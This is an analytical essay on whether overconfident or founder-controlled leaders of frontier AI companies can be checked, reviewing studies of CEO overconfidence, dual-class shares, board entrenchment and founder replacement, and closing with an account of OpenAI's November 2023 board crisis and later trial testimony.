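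Several teams have pooled studies of overconfidence and company performance in meta-analyses. Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, combined 199 studies and found that overconfidence was beneficial on average. Part of the benefit came through strategic risk taking, since overconfident leaders took more risks and companies that took more risks tended to perform better. The link was generally stronger where chief executives had more freedom to act.

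Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, also found a "weakly positive" relationship between the two. A correlation of about 0.1 counts as small by a common convention in psychology. At that strength, overconfidence would account for about 1% of the differences in performance between companies, so plenty of companies with overconfident leaders would still do badly. They attribute the benefit partly to an entrepreneurial style that combines launching new products, acting early and taking risks. The relationship was stronger in cultures that value assertiveness and performance and that tolerate uncertainty.

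In *Governance beyond borders*, Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues (2025) examined 116 results from around the world and found that the effect of overconfidence depends heavily on the country, including how well its boards work and its laws protect shareholders. A worldwide average may therefore be a poor guide to any one company, and oversight may affect whether overconfidence helps a company.

The direction of causation is also in some doubt. An executive can keep a valuable option too long only if the share price has already risen a lot, so the option measure may select leaders of companies that were doing well anyway. Some studies reduce this problem by comparing only executives who held valuable options. Malmendier and Tate's sample has a similar bias toward companies that survived. A company had to appear at least four times on lists of America's largest firms to be included, which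 would exclude many that an overconfident leader had ruined quickly.

These problems probably don't explain all of the positive link, since it appears across many studies and the results on patents are consistent with it. Moderate overconfidence often seems to help a company, particularly in a field like AI.

### Company returns and external harm

Overconfidence can be good for a company and still be a serious fault in someone who makes decisions about frontier AI risks. Nearly all this research measures profits, share prices or patents, and leaves out harm to outsiders.

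Suppose an AI company could earn $10 billion by releasing a model, but the release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the company $20 billion and outsiders $500 billion. The company's expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or $8.5 billion. The expected harm to outsiders is 0.05 × 500, or $25 billion. A leader who estimates the danger correctly might hold back, out of concern for the victims or fear of losing the company, but an overconfident leader who puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% would release the model.

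Suppose a researcher studies a hundred companies facing this choice. Those with overconfident leaders earn $8.5 billion more on average, even after counting the few disasters, so the researcher correctly reports that overconfidence improves performance. But the releases cost outsiders about three times what the companies gained. Benefits to customers would reduce the net loss, and could outweigh it if the potential disaster were smaller. The researcher can't tell from the companies' returns whether the releases did more harm than good overall.

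In Burkhard and colleagues' meta-analysis, the risk that raised returns was mostly commercial, and most commercial gambles threaten only the people who make them. Miao and colleagues recall that Steve Jobs insisted the Apple III computer have no fan or air vents, and that it overheated badly enough to damage the connections between its chips. That cost Apple money and annoyed its customers. Some bold decisions make outsiders safer, as when a company bets heavily on a vaccine. The meta-analyses therefore don't establish that overconfident AI leaders will expose the public to more danger. It is reasonable to infer this from the finding that overconfident leaders take more strategic risks, because underestimating the chance of failure is the same error whoever would suffer from the failure.

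Yi Tang and colleagues (2015) found that companies whose chief executives showed more signs of hubris were rated as engaging in more socially irresponsible activity. These ratings cover many kinds of misconduct, most of them far from catastrophic. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak (2015) counted safety problems with products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. Companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options had more of these problems, but the link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder. Founders may be more overconfident than hired executives but also care more about the company because their reputation is tied to it.

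Researchers could combine the two approaches by comparing measures of overconfidence with recalls, chemical spills and aviation incidents. They could also check whether incidents become more common after a leader wins a prize or completes a celebrated deal, using matched companies to allow for regression to the mean. The main obstacle is that serious accidents are rare. If 2% of companies normally have one each year and overconfidence raises that to 3%, a study would need about 3,800 years of company data each for overconfident leaders and for others to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Malmendier and Tate had 662 years of data for their overconfident group. Pooling several industries over a few decades might provide enough.

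An AI company could learn about its own leader much sooner from sealed forecasts. If the leader's forecast ranges narrowed after a successful launch and outcomes fell outside them more often, the board would have direct evidence that success had made the leader overconfident.

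## How founder-controlled companies perform, and for how long

Founders seem to be more overconfident than hired executives, yet investors who backed them have often done well. Shareholders would have good reason to leave founders in charge indefinitely if their companies stayed ahead for decades, but permanent control is much harder to defend if the advantage lasts only a few years.

### Returns at founder-led companies

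Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, identified 361 founder-led companies among 2,327 large American ones between 1992 and 2002. An investor who put equal sums into all the founder-led companies every July from 1993 would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year. After Fahlenbrach controlled for industry, the chief executive's shareholding and many other characteristics, the advantage was still 4.4% a year, which compounds to about 50% over the whole period.

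This is odd, because share prices should already reflect an advantage that everyone can see. In 1993 every investor knew that Bill Gates ran Microsoft. If they had also known how well founder-led companies would do, they would have paid more for the shares, and later returns would have been ordinary. Either investors underrated founders for a decade, or that decade's founders were lucky. An earlier study of 47 founder-led companies between 1980 and 1991 found no overall effect, which makes luck a little more plausible.

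Fahlenbrach also found that Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets, was 12.7% higher under founders than under later chief executives of the same company. Founders also spent over a fifth more on research and development, as we would expect from Goshen and Hamdani's theory of idiosyncratic vision.

A company's success might be the reason its founder stays, though, rather than the result. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2009), in *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance*, separated these explanations using the number of people who founded each company and the share of them who had died. Founders' deaths affect whether a company can still have a founder as chief executive, but a death decades ago should have little effect on this year's profits. The results suggest that founders improve performance, and that good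 performance makes them less likely to keep the job. A simple comparison therefore probably understates founders' contribution, because some of their best companies pass to successors. Adams and colleagues take "a largely positive view of founder control" in large American corporations.

The benefit seems to come from founders and not their families, so investors have little reason to expect the same advantage from heirs who inherit the votes. Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit (2006) found higher valuations at family companies in the Fortune 500, but Fahlenbrach notes that this was mainly where the founder was still active.

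The evidence on unequal voting rights is more mixed. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) compares companies' returns in the three years after listing with those of older companies of similar size and valuation.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return relative to similar companies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | +18.6 |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | −2.4 |
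| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | −12.1 |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | −13.8 |
| All dual-class | 924 | −1.9 |
| All single-class | 8,329 | −9.7 |

AI companies belong in the technology group, so the first row counts in their founders' favour. But a few very large successes can raise an average considerably. Among 309 companies, one that beat its match by 2,000 percentage points would add about 6.5 points to the average. Founders can also insist on unequal votes more easily when investors are very eager to own their company, so part of the gap may reflect which companies get unequal votes. Outside technology, unequal votes made little difference.

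### Why listed companies overstate founders' success

Fortune (2024) compared the 22 founder-led companies in the Fortune 500 with the rest, using a score on which 100 means that a company's shares matched the market. The median score was 202 for the founder-led companies and 92 for the others. Fortune warned that concluding from this that founders manage better would be survivor bias, the mistake of judging a group by the members that lasted long enough to be counted.

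Suppose founders run 1,000 new companies and hired managers run another 1,000. Fifty of the founders' companies end up worth $10 billion each, 250 of the managers' companies end up worth $2 billion each, and the rest fail. Both groups are worth $500 billion in total, so neither way of running a company is better on average. But someone who looks only at the survivors will find that the average founder-run company is worth five times as much as the average manager-run one.

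Fahlenbrach's method avoids part of this problem. He picked companies each July using only what investors could have known then, and he included the losses when a company later left the stock exchange. But a company had to be large already to enter his sample, and its founder had typically run it for many years, so the sample mostly missed founders who had failed early or whom investors had already replaced.

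Ritter's figures begin at listing, so they include companies that did badly afterwards but none that failed before. That suits an investor choosing among listed shares, but someone asking whether founder control is a good way to run companies in general also needs to count the early failures.

The leaders of frontier AI companies are also the ones whose companies survived. Other founders with track records made similar bets and ran out of money, and nobody now proposes deferring to them.

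### How founders manage

Good returns don't show that founders manage well from day to day. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) draws on interviews with plant managers at more than 13,000 manufacturers in 32 countries, 2,459 of them owned and run by their founders. Interviewers scored each company from 1 to 5 on 18 basic practices, such as whether it monitored production, set sensible targets and dealt with poor performance. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the companies' results. Founder-run companies averaged 2.52 and the others 2.95.

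Some of this gap arises because founders tend to run smaller and younger companies and are more common in poorer countries. Within countries, the gap was 0.61 standard deviations, and it shrank to 0.14 after Bennett and colleagues controlled for industry, company size and age, employees' education and several other factors. The lower figure may understate the problem, since poor management could have kept a founder's company small. Management scores also improved when a founder-run company changed owners, generally by much more than after other ownership changes.

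Bennett and colleagues found some support for two explanations: some founders don't realise how badly their companies are managed, while others prefer to run things their own way even at a cost. In Quartz's *We finally have proof that visionary founders make the worst CEOs*, Bennett says some founders choose less transparent practices, such as nepotistic hiring, partly because "that's the reason they got in the game".

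The same article mentions the "rich versus king" test from Noam Wasserman, who studies founders. A founder who wants to be rich will give up control if that makes the company more valuable, while one who wants to be king will accept a less valuable company to stay in charge. A lab leader who would lose money to keep control may fight hardest against an outside body with the power to stop him, so a leader's willingness to lose money is not necessarily reassuring.

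These manufacturers had between 50 and 5,000 employees, and most were nothing like a frontier AI company. Still, an AI company that doesn't track broken safeguards has much the same weakness as a factory that doesn't track defects.

### How long the advantage lasts

Estimates of how long founder-led companies outperform others vary widely. The shortest comes from the Kenan Institute's *How Long Should a Founder Remain CEO?* (2021), which analyzed more than 2,000 listed companies. Founder-led companies did better on average, but the difference fell to zero three years after listing. This is hard to reconcile with Fahlenbrach's results, in which founders were still ahead after an average of 16 years in the job. The founders in his sample may have been unusual in still being good at running a company once it was large.

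Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that were similar in size and profitability and had listed within two years of them. At the end of the year of listing, the average Tobin's Q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a lead of 14%. The lead then shrank, and seven to nine years after listing the dual-class companies fell behind, eventually by about 0.2 in Q.

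Founders seem to account for much of the early lead in valuation. Companies that combined a founder in senior management with unequal votes started with a Tobin's Q about 0.7 higher than companies with neither. At companies with equal votes, having a founder in senior management made almost no difference. The benefit was mostly at companies whose founders were 49 or younger, and those companies' valuations later fell the most.

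Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. In the first 12 years after listing, dual-class companies had valuations 9% higher than comparable single-class ones. As they matured, their valuations fell 10% more than those of single-class companies, which eliminated their lead. Their profit margins, productivity and pace of innovation also declined more, and they became slower to cut investment and jobs in bad times.

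Investors' reactions to changes in voting rights show the same pattern over a few days instead of decades. When a young company announced that it would create shares with extra votes, its share price rose by 3.5% relative to the market. When a mature company did so, the price fell by about 1%. A change to equal votes raised the share price of mature companies by 4.4% and had no clear effect on young ones.

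Regression to the mean could explain some of the fading. If companies with unusually high valuations are the ones that can demand unequal votes, their valuations will tend to fall later whoever holds the votes. Kim and Michaely tried to account for this by matching companies on their valuations at listing, and the valuations of dual-class companies still fell more. Regression to the mean is therefore less likely to explain the whole pattern, though companies with the same valuation can still have different prospects.

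Cremers and colleagues found further evidence that the votes themselves matter. They measured the "wedge" between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity. An insider with 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity has a wedge of 20 points. The average wedge grew from 14.7 points in the year of listing to 22.7 points eight years later, because insiders' stakes shrank faster than their voting power. Companies whose wedge had grown lost about 0.5 of Tobin's Q relative to single-class companies, while the rest lost about 0.2, a small enough drop that it could be due to chance.

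A wide wedge between voting power and ownership lets someone control a company while losing little money if they run it badly. At Anthropic, the founders' pledges to give away most of their stock would leave a wedge of nearly 50 percentage points in the general vote. Giving shares away differs from cashing in, however. Founders with little left to gain from a higher share price have less reason to protect it, but also less reason to rush out a dangerous model.

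### Time limits on unequal votes

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, makes the best-known case for time limits on founder control. As Cremers and colleagues summarise the argument, permanent control becomes worse for other shareholders over time for two reasons. A founder's special contribution fades as the company matures and the original vision is fulfilled. Founders also tend to sell shares, so they bear less of the loss when they use the company for their own ends.

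Founders are unlikely to correct this themselves. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a $10 billion company, and giving all shares equal votes would add $1 billion to its value. She would gain $100 million. If control is worth $200 million to her, she will keep her extra votes, even though the other shareholders would gain $900 million if she gave them up. In practice, few companies switch. Kim and Michaely found that only 56 of the 373 dual-class companies that had listed since 1994 had moved to a single class.

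Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose a sunset clause. Unequal voting rights would end after a fixed number of years unless shareholders unconnected to the founder voted to extend them. The review site Yelp adopted a simpler version when it listed in 2012, with a seven-year limit and no extension vote. About two thirds of the dual-class companies that Kim and Michaely examined had a sunset clause, but only 6.4% had one based on time. Most of the other clauses took effect only if insiders transferred their shares or let their combined stake fall below a threshold, so the insiders could choose when their control ended. Anthropic's founder share has a similar weakness, since it lapses only after most of the founders have left.

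Defenders of founder control can reply that a deadline harms the long projects that such control is supposed to protect. A founder who must face a vote in year seven may avoid a plan that will look bad until year nine. The average decline is also weak evidence about a particular founder, who may still be worth keeping. A vote on extension answers this second objection fairly well, because shareholders can keep a founder they value. It doesn't answer the first, because Goshen and Hamdani's central argument is that shareholders may fail to see what the founder sees.

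Leaders of dual-class companies may also be less entrenched than critics assume. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) found that chief executives of dual-class companies stay a median of 5.6 years after listing, compared with 4.4 years at similar single-class companies. More than half would therefore leave before a seven-year limit took effect. But a founder who steps down as chief executive can keep their voting power. In Cremers and colleagues' data, 88% of dual-class companies that listed with a founder in senior management still had that founder in a leadership role eight years later, sometimes only as a director.

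Cremers and colleagues conclude that a time limit on founder control shouldn't take effect until at least seven years after listing. That is sensible for shareholders, but it would do little about frontier risk. At Anthropic, such a limit would first apply in late 2033, and the company may make many of its most dangerous decisions before then. The limit would also shift votes from founders to ordinary shareholders, who may care less than the founders do about harm to outsiders. The public would benefit only if those shareholders wanted more caution.

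### Powerful leaders and extreme results

Average returns don't show how widely results vary. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira argued in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005) that powerful chief executives should produce more extreme results, because no one else's judgment offsets their mistakes. If four executives each typically misjudge a project's value by 30%, and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates will typically be off by only 15%. A chief executive who decides alone is typically off by the full 30%. Groups also reject more projects, good and bad, when several members have to agree.

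One study tested whether performance varies more among companies with powerful chief executives, using 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500. It counted a chief executive as more powerful if he was a founder, was the only executive on the board, or also held the other top titles. From 1992 to 1999, companies' average monthly returns, adjusted for the market, had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points in the fifth with the most powerful chief executives and 0.7 points in the fifth with the least powerful. The companies with powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers. Companies that had collapsed before 1998 couldn't be in the sample, so the true difference may be larger.

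Fahlenbrach similarly found that share prices were about 30% more volatile at founder-led companies than at others. But Jiaqi Zheng, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, finds that boards dismiss powerful chief executives less often in uncertain times and that these leaders perform better. She suggests that they share information with the board more willingly and can act faster. If she is right, a powerful leader might suit a fast-moving industry like AI, at least in terms of the company's own results.

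A wide spread of results can suit investors who own shares in many companies, because a share can lose at most 100% of its value but can gain without limit. The public's gains from safety are limited, because the best a lab can do is cause no catastrophe, and extra caution at one lab doesn't undo a disaster at another. Suppose a release becomes catastrophic only if whoever approves it underestimates its danger by at least four standard deviations of a group's typical error. If errors follow a bell curve, the group will make a mistake that large about once in 32,000 decisions. A leader whose errors are spread twice as widely will make one about once in 44, even if he is no more optimistic than the group on average.

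The bell curve probably exaggerates the difference, because very large errors tend to be more common than it implies. If the chance of exceeding a given error falls with the cube of its size, doubling the spread makes a catastrophic mistake eight times as likely rather than 700 times. Also, no one has measured whether powerful leaders' judgments about safety vary as much as their companies' returns.

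### What would settle whether founder control improves safety

Time limits on unequal voting rights could provide a natural experiment. A company like Yelp sets the end date when it lists, so the date can't be a response to accidents years later. Researchers could compare safety records before and after the extra votes expire, using similar companies without a time limit as a control. Recalls and accidents should become more common after the votes expire if founder control protects the public from impatient investors, and less common if it mainly protects leaders from criticism.

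Few companies have time limits on founder control, and a business such as a review site is unlikely to have fatal accidents. Even if researchers pooled data from several riskier industries and added companies whose controlling founder died suddenly, they might have too few serious accidents to reach a firm answer.

Researchers would have more cases to count if they studied companies' decisions. Drug and aviation regulators hold records of whether companies delayed a product, changed it or carried on after a worrying test result. Independent experts could rate how serious each result looked at the time, without knowing who ran the company or what happened next. Researchers could then see whether founders with secure control were more willing than other leaders to accept a costly delay.

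The extremes matter as well as the average. Research on powerful chief executives suggests that founder-controlled companies might include both the most careful and the most reckless. If so, it would make sense to let founders hold back a product on their own authority but require someone else's agreement to release one.

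## Whether boards can correct or replace a dominant leader

At most companies, the board of directors would give or refuse that agreement. Formally, a board can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, set their pay, hire its own experts, and order the company to hold a product back. But boards seldom use these powers against a successful leader, and when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it had to agree to his return within five days.

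### Why boards rarely overrule a leader

Most directors work part-time and learn about the company largely from the chief executive they supervise. An honest but overconfident chief executive can leave them almost as badly informed as a dishonest one who hides bad news. Suppose safety staff raise ten serious concerns in a year, and the chief executive passes on only those he thinks worth the board's time. If he underrates the danger, he may pass on two. The directors then see a company with few problems and a leader who is open about them, so they have little reason to ask for more.

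Directors may also owe their seats to the leader. If a random tenth of a board is replaced each year, 65% of its members will have joined under a chief executive who has served ten years. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, found that fraud was more likely, and less likely to come to light, at companies where more of the top executives and directors had arrived during the current chief executive's tenure. According to figures from the research given by the CFA Institute (2015), fraud was 20% more likely and detection 12% less likely when all of the top four executives had arrived under the current chief executive than when none had. The corresponding figures for directors were 19% and 14%.

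These differences would be hard to see in public records. Suppose 10 in 100 companies with independent executives commit fraud and investigators catch half of them, so 5 frauds become public and 5 stay hidden. Suppose also that 12 in 100 companies run by the chief executive's appointees commit fraud and investigators catch 44% of them, so about 5 frauds become public and nearly 7 stay hidden. If AI companies' safety failures follow the same pattern, a lab whose leader appointed the other executives could have the same public record as its rivals but more hidden incidents.

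A chief executive who is planning a fraud might appoint allies first, so the appointments could be a result of the dishonesty rather than a cause. Khanna and colleagues tested this partly by looking at vacancies created by the deaths of executives and directors, which are unrelated to fraud, and the link between appointments and fraud held. Sharing a university or past employer with the chief executive made little difference to whether a fraud came to light or whether the chief executive kept the job afterwards. Owing one's job to the leader therefore seems to matter more than sharing a background. Of the usual safeguards, only an independent audit committee (the directors who oversee the company's accounts) helped.

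Start-up founders often face a tougher board than the heads of large companies. Ewens and Malenko found that founders typically control the board when a venture-backed company begins, an independent director holds the deciding vote after the second round of investment, and investors take control later. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk avoided losing control to investors by keeping the votes that elect directors.

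Even boards with the votes to dismiss a leader seldom do so. Boards fire about 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives in an average year, the finance professor Lucian Taylor says in *The Cost of Entrenchment* (The Fiscal Times, 2011). That rate might be right if nearly all of them are doing well. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) tests this with a model in which directors gradually learn how able their chief executive is, and dismiss them when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The model reproduces the low dismissal rate only if directors behave as though replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

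Taylor attributes most of that sum to entrenchment, meaning the directors' reluctance to act, and only a small part to real costs such as severance pay. Suppose a new chief executive would add $150 million to a company's value, and replacing the current one would really cost $50 million. Directors who act as though it costs $200 million will keep the current one, and shareholders will miss a $100 million gain. Taylor estimates that ending entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3%, other things being equal.

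The estimate is indirect, because any reason for patience left out of the model is counted as reluctance. Taylor also points out that shareholders might sensibly accept a friendly board to attract a talented leader. But the model may overrate boards on frontier risk. Its directors learn from the company's performance, which will look excellent under a leader who underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe until the catastrophe happens.

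Having a successor ready seems to help. *CEO succession roulette* (2022) found that companies with formal succession plans were quicker to replace weak chief executives and suffered less uncertainty when they did. Many public companies have no such plan.

### Whether stronger boards restrain overconfident leaders

A board can also correct a leader without dismissing them. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act and new stock exchange rules required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, used these changes as a natural experiment to test whether boards can correct overconfident chief executives. They identified these executives mainly by their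 habit of holding on to valuable stock options.

An earlier draft of the study, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, reports that these executives invested more aggressively than their peers before the reforms. Afterwards, their investment moved closer to industry norms, and their companies became less risky and paid more in dividends. Their later acquisitions did better over the long term, and their companies' profits and market value improved.

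The reforms came around 2002, just after the dot-com boom ended, when many bold executives would have cut back anyway. Banerjee and colleagues therefore looked at overconfident executives whose companies had already met the new requirements. These executives faced the same economy and the same tougher fraud penalties, but their behaviour didn't change in the same way. The reforms also had no significant effect on the least confident quarter of chief executives.

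This is good evidence that the changes to boards contributed to the improvement in reported profits. It isn't conclusive, because companies that had independent boards before the law required them may have differed in other ways, and flattering accounting could explain some of the improvement.

Lawsuits seem to restrain overconfident leaders too. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* that companies with overconfident executives were more likely to be sued by their shareholders, though less so after governance improved. Once sued, overconfident chief executives appeared to act more moderately. A leader who discounts warnings may therefore still respond once ignoring them has had serious consequences.

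The fraud research and the Sarbanes-Oxley research give some support to independent audit committees. Such a committee hires the outside auditor and gets its reports directly, so it doesn't depend on the chief executive to learn what is wrong. Independence may achieve much less without direct information. Boeing's board was mostly independent while the company developed the 737 MAX airliner, two of which crashed within five months. A committee that oversees frontier risk would need people who test the models and report to it first.

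### What happens after a company replaces its chief executive

Boards tend to dismiss leaders after a bad run, so regression to the mean would usually improve results even under a new chief executive who was no better than the last. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002), in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, tried to separate this effect from better management. They studied 1,344 changes of chief executive at large American companies between 1971 and 1994, and classified 16% of them as forced. They matched each company, usually within its industry, with others whose profitability had been within 10% of its own in the year before the change. If companies recovered after a change only because their luck returned to normal, the matched companies should have recovered just as much.

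Between the year before a forced departure and three years after it, operating income rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points as a share of assets. At the matched companies it fell slightly on average, so the improvement relative to them was 1.3 points. Regression to the mean therefore explains little or none of the average gain.

But the median gain relative to the matched companies was too small to distinguish from zero. A minority of companies with large recoveries seems to have raised the average, and the typical company that forced out its leader may have gained little. Companies whose leaders left voluntarily also improved by 0.9 points relative to their matches, and Huson and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups. Their method also assumes that luck doesn't last from one year to the next, the same doubtful assumption that weakens research on how much chief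 executives affect profits.

The evidence is less clear on whether a better board chooses a better successor. The 2002 draft found no simple relationship between a board's make-up and later improvement. In the published version, *Managerial succession and firm performance* (2004), companies improved more if outsiders dominated the board. Both versions found larger gains when the new chief executive came from outside the company.

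### Replacing founders

Founders might be harder to replace than other chief executives, because their companies were built around them. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) examined 11,929 venture-backed companies founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which had replaced at least one founder. The companies that had replaced a founder were less likely than the others to go public or be acquired. But investors often replace a founder because the company is already in trouble, so the comparison may make replacement look worse than it is.

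Ewens and Marx avoided this problem by using changes to the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. When a state enforces them strictly, investors have fewer experienced executives to choose from and replace fewer founders. Fourteen states changed their rules during the period, and none did so because a particular start-up was struggling. Ewens and Marx estimated from these changes that replacing a founder made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely. Replacement seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether.

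Non-compete laws also affect how easily a start-up can hire and keep engineers, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from that. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has long refused to enforce non-compete agreements. That should make it easier for a board there to find a new chief executive, but it also lets staff follow the old one to another company.

Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, reports more mixed results for 4,172 Danish start-ups. Companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors grew considerably faster. Chen argues that the worst and best companies are the most likely to replace their founders, which would explain why a single average is misleading.

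Founders' deaths provide another natural experiment. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) compared 205 Norwegian companies founded between 1999 and 2007 whose majority owner had died with similar companies whose owner had not. The death reduced survival by about 25%, and the companies showed no sign of recovering four or five years later. The harm was greater in industries with more research spending and more educated founders. Losing a chief executive who hadn't founded the company did much less damage, so the disruption of changing leaders doesn't seem to explain the result.

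The published version of the study, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), used nearly 1,500 deaths and estimated an average effect on sales of about 60% at larger start-ups. "Larger" is relative, because most of the companies in the draft had only a handful of employees.

In Bennedsen and colleagues' research on hospital stays, the effects were larger for younger chief executives. An earlier version, from 2010, looked at deaths instead. It found that companies did worse after the death of a chief executive or a chief executive's close relative, but it found no such decline after the death of a board member. This suggests that most companies rely little on any one director. It doesn't show that boards are useless, because other directors can cover for one who dies.

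Listed companies provide the strongest evidence that losing a leader can be good for a company. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) identifies 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at American listed companies between 1980 and 2012. It measures how the company's share price moved relative to the market from the day before each death was announced to two days after.

| Sudden deaths of chief executives | Average share-price reaction |
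|---|---|
| All | −1.0% |
| Under 59 | −3.4% |
| Over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Company listed within the past six years | −4.0% |
| Company listed for longer | +0.7% |

The small overall average combines large effects in both directions. In a tenth of cases the shares fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Investors' reactions also seem to have been well founded. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

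The rises cast doubt on whether boards replace leaders in time. If shareholders were better off without an old founder, the directors could presumably have asked him to retire. Acquisitions were no more common after these deaths than at similar companies, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that investors were hoping for a takeover. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders' greater control makes both their talents and their failings matter more.

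Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder helped the company, while Becker and Hvide found that losing one was disastrous. These findings seem to conflict, but part of the explanation must be that a death gives a company no time to prepare, whereas Ewens and Marx measured the benefit where investors could find an able successor. The company's age probably matters too, since Becker and Hvide found large effects in companies up to seven years old and weaker ones after that. A young company depends on knowledge and relationships that only the founder has, while an older one has had time to hire other leaders and write down how things work.

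However, founders age along with their companies, so it is hard to tell from the share-price data whether a company has outgrown its founder or the founder is past their best. Some founders also remain valuable long after listing. *Founder CEOs and innovation* (2020), which also used sudden deaths at American listed companies, found that replacing a founder with a professional chief executive was associated with a 43.8% fall in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

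Anthropic is about five years old and depends heavily on research, so losing its leaders now would probably hurt it. These studies measure only the effect on the company. A board that wanted to dismiss a leader over safety would have to weigh the likely harm to the company against a public benefit it couldn't measure.

### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's directors had an unusually strong legal position in 2023. They ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and its charter put the mission ahead of investors' returns. The six directors were Sam Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

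On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to take Altman back and employees demanded an explanation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. The dismissal also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Murati told Altman in a text message that things looked "very bad" for him, but she too was asking the directors for a fuller justification.

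The directors looked for other ways to keep the company going. They met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever later confirmed in court. On Sunday night they appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group and offered jobs to their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it, said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and later voted to bring Altman back.

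Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined the board. Altman agreed to an outside investigation and at first had no board seat.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm also found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It found that they had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders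 or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published. OpenAI has not published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back.

### What the directors knew

In 2026, several of the people involved testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. Toner said that no single event had led to the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Newsday (2026), and said the decision began when Sutskever confided his worries to her.

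Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The directors therefore based their decision on much more than their public statement suggested.

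They also knew how little Altman sometimes told them. Shivon Zilis was a director in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became its most important product. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the release happened without any communication with directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

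Murati gave the testimony most relevant to frontier risk. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no", Harrison Dupré reports. If she is right, a director who relied on Altman's word on whether a model had been through the proper checks could have been badly misled.

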